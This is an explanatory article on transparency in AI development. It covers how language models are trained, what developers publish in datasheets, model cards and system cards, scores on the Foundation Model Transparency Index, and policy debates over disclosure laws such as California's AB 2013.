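# Transparency about AI training data and model behaviour

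## How a model is made and what developers publish about it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, as do many coding assistants and search tools. Developers, the companies and research groups that build the models, run a learning procedure over enormous quantities of text and, increasingly, images and sound. This material is called the model's training data. Transparency means giving outsiders information about the training data and about what the finished model does, and developers differ widely in how much of either they publish.

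A model's parameters are the numbers inside it, usually billions of them, that determine its output for a given input. Training is the process of setting these numbers. Developers count text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word.

The process is easiest to follow in a model whose makers published all of it, such as Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) described each stage of the model's training, and they released the data, the code and the intermediate versions. Most developers publish far less. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored the documents behind 41 model releases on 24 yes-or-no criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford scorecard of developers' disclosure. Of these releases, 27 were open-weight, which means that anyone can download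 the finished parameters but the data and code stay largely private. The other 14 also came with substantial access to data and code. The sample excluded models that a company offers only through its own website or programming interface, which are the most closed part of the market. A zero means that the documents did not meet the criterion, though the developer may still have done the work.

### From raw text to a released model

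Developers first collect training data. They usually start with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and add computer code, books, academic papers and sometimes material licensed from publishers. The Olmo team assembled a pool of about 9 trillion tokens, including a new collection of academic PDFs that it converted to plain text. At this stage a developer can record where and when it obtained each item, under what licence, and whether the site's owner had objected to its use.

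The rule a developer uses to respect website owners' objections can greatly affect how much data remains. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), a report on a publicly funded Swiss model, compared two such rules on one collection of web pages with images. Dropping the sites whose owners had opted out removed roughly 2% of the collection. Keeping only sites that appeared in a database of opt-out files would have removed roughly 96%. An outsider who knows only that a developer "respects opt-outs" cannot tell which rule it used, and outsiders often know even less. Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 met Islam and Zaman's criterion for the size of the data, five met the criterion for how the developer acquired it, and one met the criterion for naming public datasets.

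The developer then filters and mixes the text. Software removes duplicates, spam and some personal information, and often a second, smaller model grades each document for quality. For its multilingual web text, the Apertus team kept the highest-rated tenth of documents in each major language, using a grader it had trained on examples it considered good. Such a filter therefore reflects someone's judgement of good writing. The developer also decides how often to show the model each source. From their 9-trillion-token pool, Ettinger and colleagues drew a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, repeating some of the better documents and leaving others out. A list of sources describes the pool rather than the mix the model was trained on, and only the developer has the record of how it made the mix, unless it publishes that too. Ten of the 27 open-weight releases described their processing methods well enough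 to earn credit.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of learning. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its error, or loss, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. The loss is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The training procedure then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this across trillions of tokens. For the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, this took around 47 days on as many as 1,024 specialised chips. The 47 days include two shorter stages, one on selected code, mathematics and question-answering material and one on long documents. During training, the developer accumulates logs, settings and checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model.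 Outsiders see the general outline of pretraining best. All 41 releases described its stages, but only two accounted fully for the computing power used in the final run.

A pretrained model continues text. It does not reliably answer a question, follow an instruction or decline a dangerous request, and developers train it further to do these things. In this post-training the Olmo team used three methods in sequence:

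- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers;
- preference tuning, in which it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other;
- reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and a score, such as whether the sum came out right, strengthens the successful ones.

Developers hold the examples, the ratings, the scoring rules and the results of abandoned attempts. Other models generated much of this material. Islam and Zaman excluded post-training from their audit, but Xu and colleagues observe that even the strongest open-weight models are typically released without "the data, code, recipes, and values behind them". They use "values" to mean the principles a developer trains the model to follow. The Apertus team publishes its model's principles as a charter.

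The last step is release. Outsiders can type questions into a closed model and read its answers. They can also run an open-weight model privately, modify it and examine its parameters, but they can't see what produced those parameters. On the 24 pretraining criteria, the open-weight releases averaged 5.2 and none scored above 10, while the more open group ranged from 14 to 18. Part of that gap is due to how the groups were defined, because the access to data and code that put models in the second group also earned them points. The change in scores over time is more informative. Islam and Zaman compared successive releases within ten model families and found that scores fell in 11 cases, rose in six and stayed level in seven. Meta named the data sources and their proportions for its first Llama model but gave no equivalent breakdown for the later ones.

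### Why a list of data is not a description of behaviour

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. If a bank's program refuses withdrawals above a limit, some line of code sets that limit, and anyone with the code can find it. The programmers of a language model instead write the procedure by which it learns. How the model responds to a question about medication or a request to forge a letter depends on billions of parameters set during training, rather than on a particular line of code. Researchers can so far interpret only fragments of what those parameters do.

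Even people who hold a complete inventory of the training data therefore cannot tell from it how the model will behave. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), for example, describes how the company tried to forecast its new model's performance before training finished. It trained much smaller models in the same way and fitted a curve to their results, *L*(*C*) = *aC*<sup>*b*</sup> + *c*, where *L* is the loss (the average error over a large body of text), *C* is the amount of computing and the other letters are constants. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of its computing. OpenAI also forecast how many of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve. These forecasts were good for most of the problems, though the model did worse than forecast on the easiest group. On a reasoning test called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models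 had got worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, and OpenAI conceded that some capabilities "remain hard to predict". Loss changes smoothly as computing increases, but the ability to do a particular task often does not, and users and regulators usually want to know about particular tasks.

Withheld information is what a developer knows about a model but does not publish, such as the sources of its training data or the results of a safety test. Unknown behaviour is what the model would do in situations that nobody, including the developer, has tested or can predict. A law can compel a developer to disclose withheld information, but the most it can do about unknown behaviour is require someone to investigate it.

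Developers withhold some information about behaviour, such as unpublished test results, and they do not know everything about their own data. OpenAI discovered during its checks that parts of BIG-bench, a collection of test questions, had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, and it dropped that test from its reported results. None of the 14 more open releases earned credit for describing the mix of languages in its data. That mix is not secret, and outsiders with access to the data could in principle measure it.

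### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Developers can publish such information in three kinds of document, the earliest of which is the datasheet, which describes a dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet stating its characteristics and test results. A datasheet is a set of questions for the dataset's creator about why the dataset exists, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, its uses, and how it will be distributed and maintained. For example, the creator is asked whether the data is a sample of something larger and, if so, whether it is representative, and whether the people in it consented and can withdraw. The questions discourage yes-or-no answers, and Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill them in, since part of the purpose was to make creators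 think before they collected anything. A datasheet is the creator's own account, and the paper states explicitly that it is no "verification or proof" of what a dataset contains.

Model cards describe the trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one or two pages with nine sections, including the intended uses, the uses to avoid, the test data and the results. The main concern was that models perform unevenly across groups of people. Commercial face-recognition systems had failed far more often on darker-skinned women, and purchasers had no way of finding this out beforehand. The card was therefore to report results separately for different groups and for combinations of groups. The worked examples were two single-purpose models, a smile detector and a filter for toxic comments. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that details of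 the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", in which case a minimal description would be enough, and they did not expect companies to reveal proprietary techniques.

A general-purpose chatbot has no single job to be tested on, so the documents about it have grown longer. A system card is a developer's report, published with a model, on the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. The one in OpenAI's GPT-4 report covered disinformation, privacy, cybersecurity and weapons proliferation, among other subjects, and described how outside experts had tried to provoke harmful answers. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the system card as the successor to the model card at the large companies. It notes that the older, shorter model card is often incomplete among the many smaller developers who share models online, and that the sections on testing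 and limitations are frequently missing.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI's publications show how the balance between describing data and describing tests has shifted. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, listed every dataset in the model's pretraining mix. Filtered text from Common Crawl made up 60% of the mix, and WebText2, a set of web pages gathered by following links, another 22%. Two collections of books, Books1 and Books2, supplied 8% each, and English-language Wikipedia 3%. The paper also gave the size of each dataset, from 3 billion tokens for Wikipedia to 410 billion for Common Crawl, and how many passes training made through it.

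The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Training ran for 300 billion tokens, so the 60% from Common Crawl came to 180 billion. That was less than half of the Common Crawl text available, while the Wikipedia text was used more than three times. The researchers also reported that filtering had cut the Common Crawl text from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. They admitted that a bug had left some test questions in the data and that retraining would have cost too much. But they described Books1 and Books2 only as "internet-based books corpora", so a novelist has no way to check whether her book was in either.

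Three years later, the equivalent passage in the GPT-4 report mentioned publicly available data, "such as internet data", and data licensed from third parties. OpenAI declined to give the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing, the training method or how it had built the dataset. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", without explaining which reason applied to which omission. It also planned to show further technical details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness. The report did list GPT-4's results on more than thirty examinations, from the bar exam to a sommelier's test, and the system card was published with it.

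### What full disclosure looks like

Apertus, released by ETH Zürich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre, shows that a developer can still publish what went into a model. The current version, 1.5, has 8 and 70 billion parameter sizes. Xu and colleagues publicly list every training dataset with its version and licence, and each can be downloaded. They also published the filtering code and the post-training examples, and for the first version the team filled in the European Union's template for a public summary of training data. They report that they could not check some image collections for opt-outs because the collections no longer carried the address of the original page. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a similar release, with checkpoints and data mixtures from every major stage.

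This openness depends on what the developer chose to collect. The Apertus team used no paywalled sources and left out material under restrictive licences, so it had no data it was obliged to withhold. A developer that has bought access to a newspaper's archive can say so, but usually cannot publish the archive. Openness may also reduce performance. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail open-weight ones, though Olmo 3 came close to its nearest open-weight rival on many tests.

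Even a fully released model can depend on many earlier models and datasets. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026), researchers traced what one version of Olmo 3 was built from, including the models and datasets that helped make its training data. They found 409 separate items, in chains up to eight steps long. That count is a minimum, because they could follow each chain only as far as someone had documented it.

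## Why opacity is held to be a central concern, and who disagrees

The Allen Institute published Olmo 3's training data voluntarily. A public dispute over whether governments should require developers to disclose such data began in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4.

### The pause letter and the reply

The dispute began with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. By early May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wrote that companies were racing to build systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". During the pause, developers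 and independent experts would agree on shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. If the companies did not stop quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

The first work in the letter's references was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of ever-larger language models. The researchers who wrote it rejected the letter. In a reply on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR 2023), they argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing: worker exploitation, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They called for regulation that would require companies to document and disclose their training data and their models' architectures (the design of the network that the parameters belong to), and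 to answer for what their products put out.

Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's four writers, also proposed the model card. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she made the more practical objection that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

Like the critics, the letter's signatories wanted independent audits, legal liability for harm and ways to mark machine-made media, and both sides thought that technology executives should not make these decisions alone. But the signatories thought the danger grows with what the systems can do, so their priority was to control how fast those capabilities increase. The critics traced the danger to how companies treat data, workers and the public, and wanted first to make companies show what they are doing.

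### The case for requiring disclosure

Advocates of mandatory transparency argue that people outside AI developers bear much of the risk but cannot judge it without facts that the developers hold. Because developers have reasons to keep those facts to themselves, advocates conclude that the law should require disclosure.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) made the case for treating opacity as a central concern at length, for a government audience. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the same month he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047. The report found "systemic opacity in key areas" and singled out data acquisition, safety and security practices, testing before release, and what happens after release. It endorses no particular law. Its approach, which it sums up as "trust but verify", is for companies to publish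 information to a clear standard, with some independent means of checking it. In 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defending California's training-data law in court, argued more bluntly that the companies that build these systems should not also decide what the public learns about them.

Outsiders bear risks, but they want to know different things. An illustrator whose pictures went into a model wants to know about the data. A worker who filters a model's disturbing output wants to know about pay and protection, and a hospital considering a chatbot wants to know how often it gives wrong advice. A single disclosure requirement is unlikely to serve all of them equally well.

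The claim that outsiders need the developer's facts is harder to assess. They can learn a lot about a model by using it, much as a driver can judge a car's brakes without knowing how the factory made them. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), organisations that cannot see how a vendor trained its model rely instead on observed performance and on monitoring the system in use.

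Outside testing cannot recover some facts, though, and the case for disclosure is strongest for those. If a model saw an exam's questions during training, its score is weak evidence of its ability, and only someone with access to the training data can measure the overlap directly. Help Net Security reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Determining whether AI systems became more dangerous or were just used more would require usage figures for each year, which the developers hold.

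### What the Transparency Index measured

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed measure of how much developers voluntarily disclose. ("Foundation model" is its term for a general-purpose model.) It scored 13 companies on 100 one-point criteria, of which 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its distribution and use. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and for the other six the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every item independently and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies then saw their draft scores and could add or correct information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

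| Company | Model assessed | Parameters published? | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Yes | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | No | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Yes | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | No | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | No | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | No | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | No | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Yes | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Yes | 26 |
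| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | No | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | No | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | No | 14 |

The average was 40.69. (One passage of the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the figures above produce that average.) The companies did worst on the properties of their training data, earning 15% of the available points. Eight scored zero on all five criteria in that group, which cover the data's size, languages and subject areas, outside access to it, and whether anyone could reproduce it. The next weakest groups were usage figures (25%), computing (26%), the model's impact after release (29%) and the acquisition of data (31%). Only IBM named the sources it licensed data from, although the press has reported many such deals.

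Developers published far more about rules for users, safeguards for business customers and the release process. All 13 published terms of use and change logs. Wan and colleagues point out that terms of use help a company defend itself in court and that change logs make its product easier to build on. Disclosure about tests of behaviour was similarly uneven. Twelve companies published results on what their models can do, but only two released the code and prompts others would need to repeat those tests. Four reported risk tests at the time of release, and three reported how well their safeguards worked. None disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions.

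The total should not carry too much weight, because each criterion counts the same. A company gains as much by reporting its data centres' water use as by reporting a test for dangerous behaviour. The index and the California report are also not independent. Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of the report and helps lead the index, and several colleagues worked on both.

### Reading the fall from 58 to 40

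The index's average scores, which were 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025, do not measure the same thing from year to year. Press reports usually lead with the trend in these scores, which looks like a collapse.

The researchers rewrote the criteria for 2025, keeping nine of the 100 unchanged, adapting 36 from older ones and adding 55 new ones. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the team set a higher standard so that companies would earn points only for useful information. Previously, a developer could earn a point for describing its model's abilities in very general terms, such as "text generation". Now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. The team relaxed other criteria, asking for the five largest data sources instead of all of them.

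The list of companies also changed. Nine companies appeared in both years, and the researchers' reported changes imply that their average score fell by only five or six points. Roughly two thirds of the headline drop therefore came from the change in the list. Four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5.

The scores also depend heavily on how the team gathered information. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to fill in reports for the first time, and companies published new information on an average of 16.6 criteria as a result. That produced much of the rise from 37 to 58. In 2025 Anthropic and Mistral no longer filled in reports, and companies that do not report for themselves tend to score about half as much as those that do. Some of the gap is probably because secretive companies are less willing to take part, but some is because researchers cannot find everything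 a company could tell them.

Some of the decline is real, however. Wan and colleagues compared answers on criteria that had not changed and found that companies now withhold some facts they used to disclose. AI21 Labs reported 1.2 trillion tokens of training data in 2024 but gave no figure for its newer model. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Companies also became less willing to take part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 that the researchers approached submitted reports, compared with seven of 23 a year later. The evidence supports the claim that several large developers became less transparent, from an already low level, but not that the industry's transparency dropped by about a third in a year.

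There is no newer edition of the index to settle the matter. In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated the 2025 index as the latest and advised readers to be careful with the comparison. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a broad annual survey of AI, also reports a decline in transparency during 2025, but it takes that finding from the same index and is not a second measurement. The scores describe the companies' flagship models as of May 2025.

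Developers of open-weight models are not consistently more transparent than those that keep their parameters private. The five open-weight developers scored 50 on average, against about 35 for the eight others, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole of that lead. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are much better known, averaged about 30. Disclosure about pretraining also tended to fall from one version to the next in the audit by Islam and Zaman, who had ChatGPT draft the scores and then checked each one themselves.

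Transparency scores are higher on a different set of questions. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests of language models for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions based on the EU AI Act's documentation requirements. The average score was 64%, and Apertus scored highest, at 90%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and two small Llama models from Meta each scored about 74%, whereas OpenAI and Meta scored 35 and 31 out of 100 on the Stanford index. The two assessments used different questions and covered different models, because Wan and colleagues assessed each company's flagship. A company can document a small downloadable model thoroughly and reveal little about the one that most of its customers use. Anyone who quotes a transparency score should therefore say which model it describes and what the questions were.

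### Would developers disclose without a law?

Developers have reasons to withhold information. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, that companies regard their computing as a competitive advantage, and that publishing a model's risks could expose its developer to further lawsuits. The companies' own explanations partly match these. For 27 of the 100 criteria, Anthropic used the same sentence describing the information as proprietary. Google argued more specifically that details about training data could help someone poison it by planting harmful material where the developer will collect it, and that exact computing figures, combined with other facts, could help rivals and attackers reconstruct Google's methods.

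These reasons have some force, but they do not prevent disclosure altogether. IBM met all 34 criteria on data, computing and other inputs, and even published a cost estimate of $10 million for one of its models, a small one with 8 billion parameters. Its example shows that full disclosure is possible for a company selling modest models to businesses, but it is weaker evidence of what a developer competing to build the most capable system would lose by disclosing. The companies thought to use the most computing were also the most secretive about how much they used.

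Customers with bargaining power seem to get more information. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, against about 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers and about 23 for the two that sell mainly to consumers. Wan and colleagues plausibly suggest that a firm that builds a product on a model asks questions before it buys because it takes on the model's risks. Four companies are a small group, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39. Still, if they are right, contracts can provide some of the information business customers need. A legal duty to disclose would make the most difference for people who have no contract with the developer and no bargaining power, such as an author whose books are in the training data.

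One alternative is to let the courts deal with harm after it happens. For instance, Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle the copyright case *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The threat of such payments should make developers more careful with data. But a claimant first has to discover that a developer used her work, which is information that disclosure would provide. Lawsuits may also make developers more secretive.

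Public pressure is another alternative, and it has had some effect. Eight of the 13 companies now describe how they protect their models' parameters from theft, some because the index's researchers asked. But companies can withdraw what they volunteer, as the AI21 Labs and OpenAI examples show. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter, published a review of companies' safety practices. According to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), no company scored above a C+, and the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened earlier safety commitments. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so it is an interested party, but readers can compare the old and new commitments themselves.

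All this makes a good case for some legal duty, but it does not show that every fact must be public, because a regulator or auditor could receive some in confidence. The EU AI Act will provide a partial test because it requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties from August 2026. Wan and colleagues expect this requirement to raise scores on data.

### If the danger is capability and pace

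People who want to slow AI down would object that even if every developer published its data sources, test results and computing use, the next model would be no less capable and would arrive no later. It might even arrive sooner, since rivals could copy what worked, which is close to Google's own reason for secrecy. The letter's signatories also wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that developers could go ahead only after showing that a system was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Under a disclosure rule, the developer still decides whether to build and release, and outsiders learn of the decision afterwards, which is too late for someone who believes that the next model could do irreversible damage.

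This is a strong objection to relying on disclosure alone but a weaker one to requiring disclosure, because slowing down also depends on it. The letter's signatories asked for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and for governments to track large concentrations of computing power. A government could not enforce either without knowing who was training what. OpenAI had just declined to publish GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it, and in the 2025 index only IBM and Writer disclosed the computing power used in their final training runs. Mitchell's question about what counts as more powerful than GPT-4 can't be answered well while such figures are secret.

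DAIR also replied that the speed of development results from companies' decisions and their pursuit of profit, and that regulation should shape those decisions directly. A six-month pause on larger models would have left GPT-4 on sale and done nothing for the artists and data workers whom existing systems had already affected. Someone who gives most weight to those harms has little reason to prioritize a pause.

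A competitor learns relatively little about how to build a better model from a list of data sources or a set of safety results, but a lot from a full account of the architecture and training method. DAIR asked for architectures as well as data, and the request for architectures is the hardest part of its demand to reconcile with slowing the race. Someone who worries mainly about pace can consistently support publishing safety tests and oppose publishing training methods.

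### If developers do not know either

The letter's phrase about creators who cannot understand their own systems suggests another objection. The most important facts about a powerful model may concern behaviour that its developer does not know about and so cannot disclose. A duty to disclose would then produce a long report on the situations the developer did test, and readers may take its length as evidence of safety.

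The objection is reasonable, but developers already know most of what the index asks about, and the wide range of scores shows that some are more willing than others to share it. In some cases, a developer can also earn a point on the 2025 index by explaining that it lacks a piece of information and naming who has it. IBM and Writer, for example, said they lack information about how intensively their business customers use their models.

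Bommasani and colleagues go further and recommend policies that generate evidence where little exists. They propose a system for reporting harmful events after release, because even a well-designed safety policy will miss some of them. Such reports will not predict what an untested model will do, and learning from failures is not enough for someone who thinks a single failure could be catastrophic.

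### Seeing, understanding and control

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford questioned the ideal of transparency in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), an article about algorithms. They argued that people who call for transparency tend to assume that anyone who can see inside a system will understand it, and that anyone who understands it can hold its owners to account. But readers may lack the expertise to understand what is disclosed, or the company may bury the important item among thousands of trivial ones. Exposing a fault may also change nothing if nobody has the power to act on it. Ananny and Crawford also warned that disclosure can shift responsibility onto individuals, who must then inform and protect themselves.

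For example, IBM's report in the index states that its model scored 0.85 for explicit content and 0.81 for leaking personal information on a test called ATTAQ, where higher is better. This precise answer earns a point, but a clinic could not tell from it whether 0.81 is good enough for handling patients' records. IBM's total of 95 also does not show that its models are safer than anyone else's. *Silent Updates* (2026), a scorecard of what AI providers disclose about their models and services, conversely warns that a low score reflects missing public information and is not evidence of misconduct.

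One reply is that most people do not need to read these documents, because journalists, researchers, rival companies and lawyers can read them on their behalf, as accountants do with company accounts. This answers the worry about expertise fairly well, provided the documents contain enough detail for a specialist to use.

Publication does less to address power. Bommasani and colleagues combine it with legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models, and they want existing regulators to act on the harms that come to light. In proposing these sensible additions, they concede much of Ananny and Crawford's point, since regulators and courts would then hold developers to account, using what is published to know where to look.

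The two works also differ about trust. The California report presents greater transparency as a way to increase public trust, and cites a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. Ananny and Crawford doubted that transparency reliably builds trust. They seem to be right, because the effect depends on what the developer reveals. The public should trust a company less, for example, if it discloses that it skipped a safety test.

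## Choosing what to disclose, to whom, and what may be withheld

If published information mostly helps regulators, courts and journalists know where to look, anyone drafting a disclosure requirement must first decide what those readers should look for. Legislators often leave this open. AB 2013, California's training-data law, drew supporters with different aims as it moved through the legislature in 2024. One committee wanted Californians to be able to make informed purchases. Another hoped for less biased systems, fewer false answers, and progress on privacy and copyright. The California Labor Federation wanted workers to know what was behind software that might judge their performance. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the bill's amendments. After objections from industry, legislators replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level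 summary" and let developers give the data's size in general ranges. These changes removed detail that might have served the bill's aims, which remained as broad as before.

### Matching the detail to the purpose

Shen and colleagues, a group at Stanford, sort disclosures by what the outsider ends up holding. Suppose a developer trained its model partly on a newspaper's archive. It could give an outsider any of the following:

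- a description of the dataset, stating that it contains news articles, roughly how many, and how the developer cleaned them;
- a description of the supply chain, stating where the articles came from, under what licence, and who labelled them for what pay;
- a membership query, in which a reporter enters one article and gets back a yes or a no;
- a sample of the articles themselves;
- the full dataset.

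The developer writes the descriptions, and readers have to take them largely on trust. Queries, samples and full access let outsiders examine the data in some form. According to Shen and colleagues, no current policy requires membership queries.

The researchers then matched each of 14 purposes to the least detail that would serve it. The difference between that detail and a broad summary is clearest from the point of view of particular readers.

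| Reader and question | Least detail that answers it | Does a broad summary supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| An author: is my book in the training data? | A membership query for the book | No. She may learn that the developer used books, and perhaps from which collection. |
| A privacy regulator: did the developer use citizens' personal data, and how did it get it? | A description of the personal data and how the developer collected it, plus access to the dataset if the regulator wants to check | Partly. It gives a yes or no on personal data, but often little on how the developer collected it. |
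| A researcher: were these test questions in the training data? | A membership query for each question | No. A description of the developer's filtering helps only if she accepts its word. |
| A buyer: which product suits my work? | Descriptions of sources, dates and processing, plus a large sample if the data must represent the buyer's customers | Partly, if rival developers answer the same questions in comparable terms. |

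The researcher's case shows why a drafter must decide whether readers should be told something or be able to check it. A developer can describe its data by stating that it removed known test questions. Readers need to query the data to find out whether a particular question slipped through, and they need access to the data itself to confirm that the query system returns accurate results.

A summary of training data gives an author at best a lead on whether her work was used. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wonders whether Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, trained on one of her drawings. A summary might name a source and the period of collection, and she could check whether her drawing was online there at the time. AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of works. A membership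 query would serve her better, though someone would have to decide what counts as a match. A query that looks for exact text would miss a paraphrase or a translation of a book.

Training data may be the wrong thing for a buyer to ask about. Shen and colleagues point out that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. A developer with lopsided data can give more weight to underrepresented groups, and one with balanced data can still train a model badly. A clinic choosing a chatbot would usually learn more from tests on clinical questions than from a list of medical journals in the training data. The list still has some use as a warning, since a model trained on no recent medical literature is a poor candidate even if its answers are fluent.

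Questioning a chatbot will not show whether people consented to the use of their data, or what the workers who labelled it earned. Shen and colleagues cite reporting on Kenyan annotators who did traumatising work without job security, and they want transparency laws to cover such labour explicitly. A drafter who cares about this has to ask for supply-chain information and give workers a way to complain, because they are among the few people who would know if that information was false.

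### Three fallacies

Shen and colleagues describe three fallacies in data-transparency policy, each of which they call a gap. The specification gap is the mismatch between a law's aims and the detail it requires. The enforcement gap is between what a law requires and what companies truthfully publish. The impact gap is between truthful publication and any change in what companies do.

Campaigners for AI transparency often cite the nutrition label as a model, but American regulators have policed food labels weakly. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration took random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped such sampling, and it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. These figures are old, but AI disclosures are probably even harder to check, because a buyer can measure the vitamin C in a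 carton of juice but not the number of books a developer used to train a chatbot.

AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. Enforcement would likely come through California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful business practices that lets the attorney general sue. Private parties can sue too, but only if they lost money because the developer failed to disclose. An author whose complaint is that a developer used her book would find that hard to show, and she could not recover penalties. Enforcement may be getting stronger, since the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty, according to Popular AI. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) also describes the attorney general as building expertise in AI.

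Even accurate information may change nothing. American home buyers receive around 50 disclosure forms, yet predatory lending continues. Consumers also need alternatives. If every model that writes good news copy was trained on copyrighted journalism, a reader who objects has no other model to buy. Disclosure rules can also have unintended effects. After the United States began requiring labels to declare sesame, more foods listed it, because companies risked less by declaring too much than too little. An AI developer can similarly state that its training data "may include" copyrighted and personal material, whether or not it does.

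These problems affect some purposes more than others. A rule meant to help consumers depends on many people reading the disclosures, understanding them and switching products. An author who discovers that a developer copied her book can go to a lawyer whether or not anyone switches. A rule for authors therefore relies less on the market, but it needs much more detailed disclosures. Shen and colleagues argue mainly by analogy with older disclosure laws, because AB 2013 had only just taken effect when they wrote. Nobody yet knows how large its enforcement and impact gaps will be.

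### Who should receive it

Public disclosure reaches people whom legislators would not have thought to list as recipients, such as an illustrator, a local reporter or a graduate student with a new way of spotting errors. They can use the information without asking permission and check each other's conclusions. But rivals and attackers can read it too, and a developer cannot make a fact secret again once it is public. Shen and colleagues recommend writing public documents for intermediaries such as journalists, who can explain them to everyone else.

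A company that builds a product on a model, such as a chatbot for tax software, needs to know how recent the training data is and whether the company could be drawn into a copyright dispute. It can receive this information under a confidentiality agreement. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in health care, will require providers to tell the organisations that deploy these systems about the datasets used. But a customer that has already built its product may prefer not to publicise bad news about its supplier.

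Laws can give regulators the power to demand the dataset itself, so regulators are the natural recipients of any disclosure that needs checking. They can compare a public summary with the developer's records and penalise the developer if the two disagree. Their weakness is staffing. Shen and colleagues doubt that existing privacy and consumer agencies have the expertise to investigate a misleading data disclosure, and a regulator without that expertise may collect files and never examine them.

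Vetted researchers and auditors, outsiders approved to see confidential material, can supply the missing skill. Who approves them matters a great deal, because a developer that picks its own examiners can choose friendly ones. Courts can also grant restricted access. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, the court allowed the writers who sued to inspect training data for unauthorised use of their work. Inspection gives a claimant far more information than a public summary would, but only after she has begun an expensive lawsuit.

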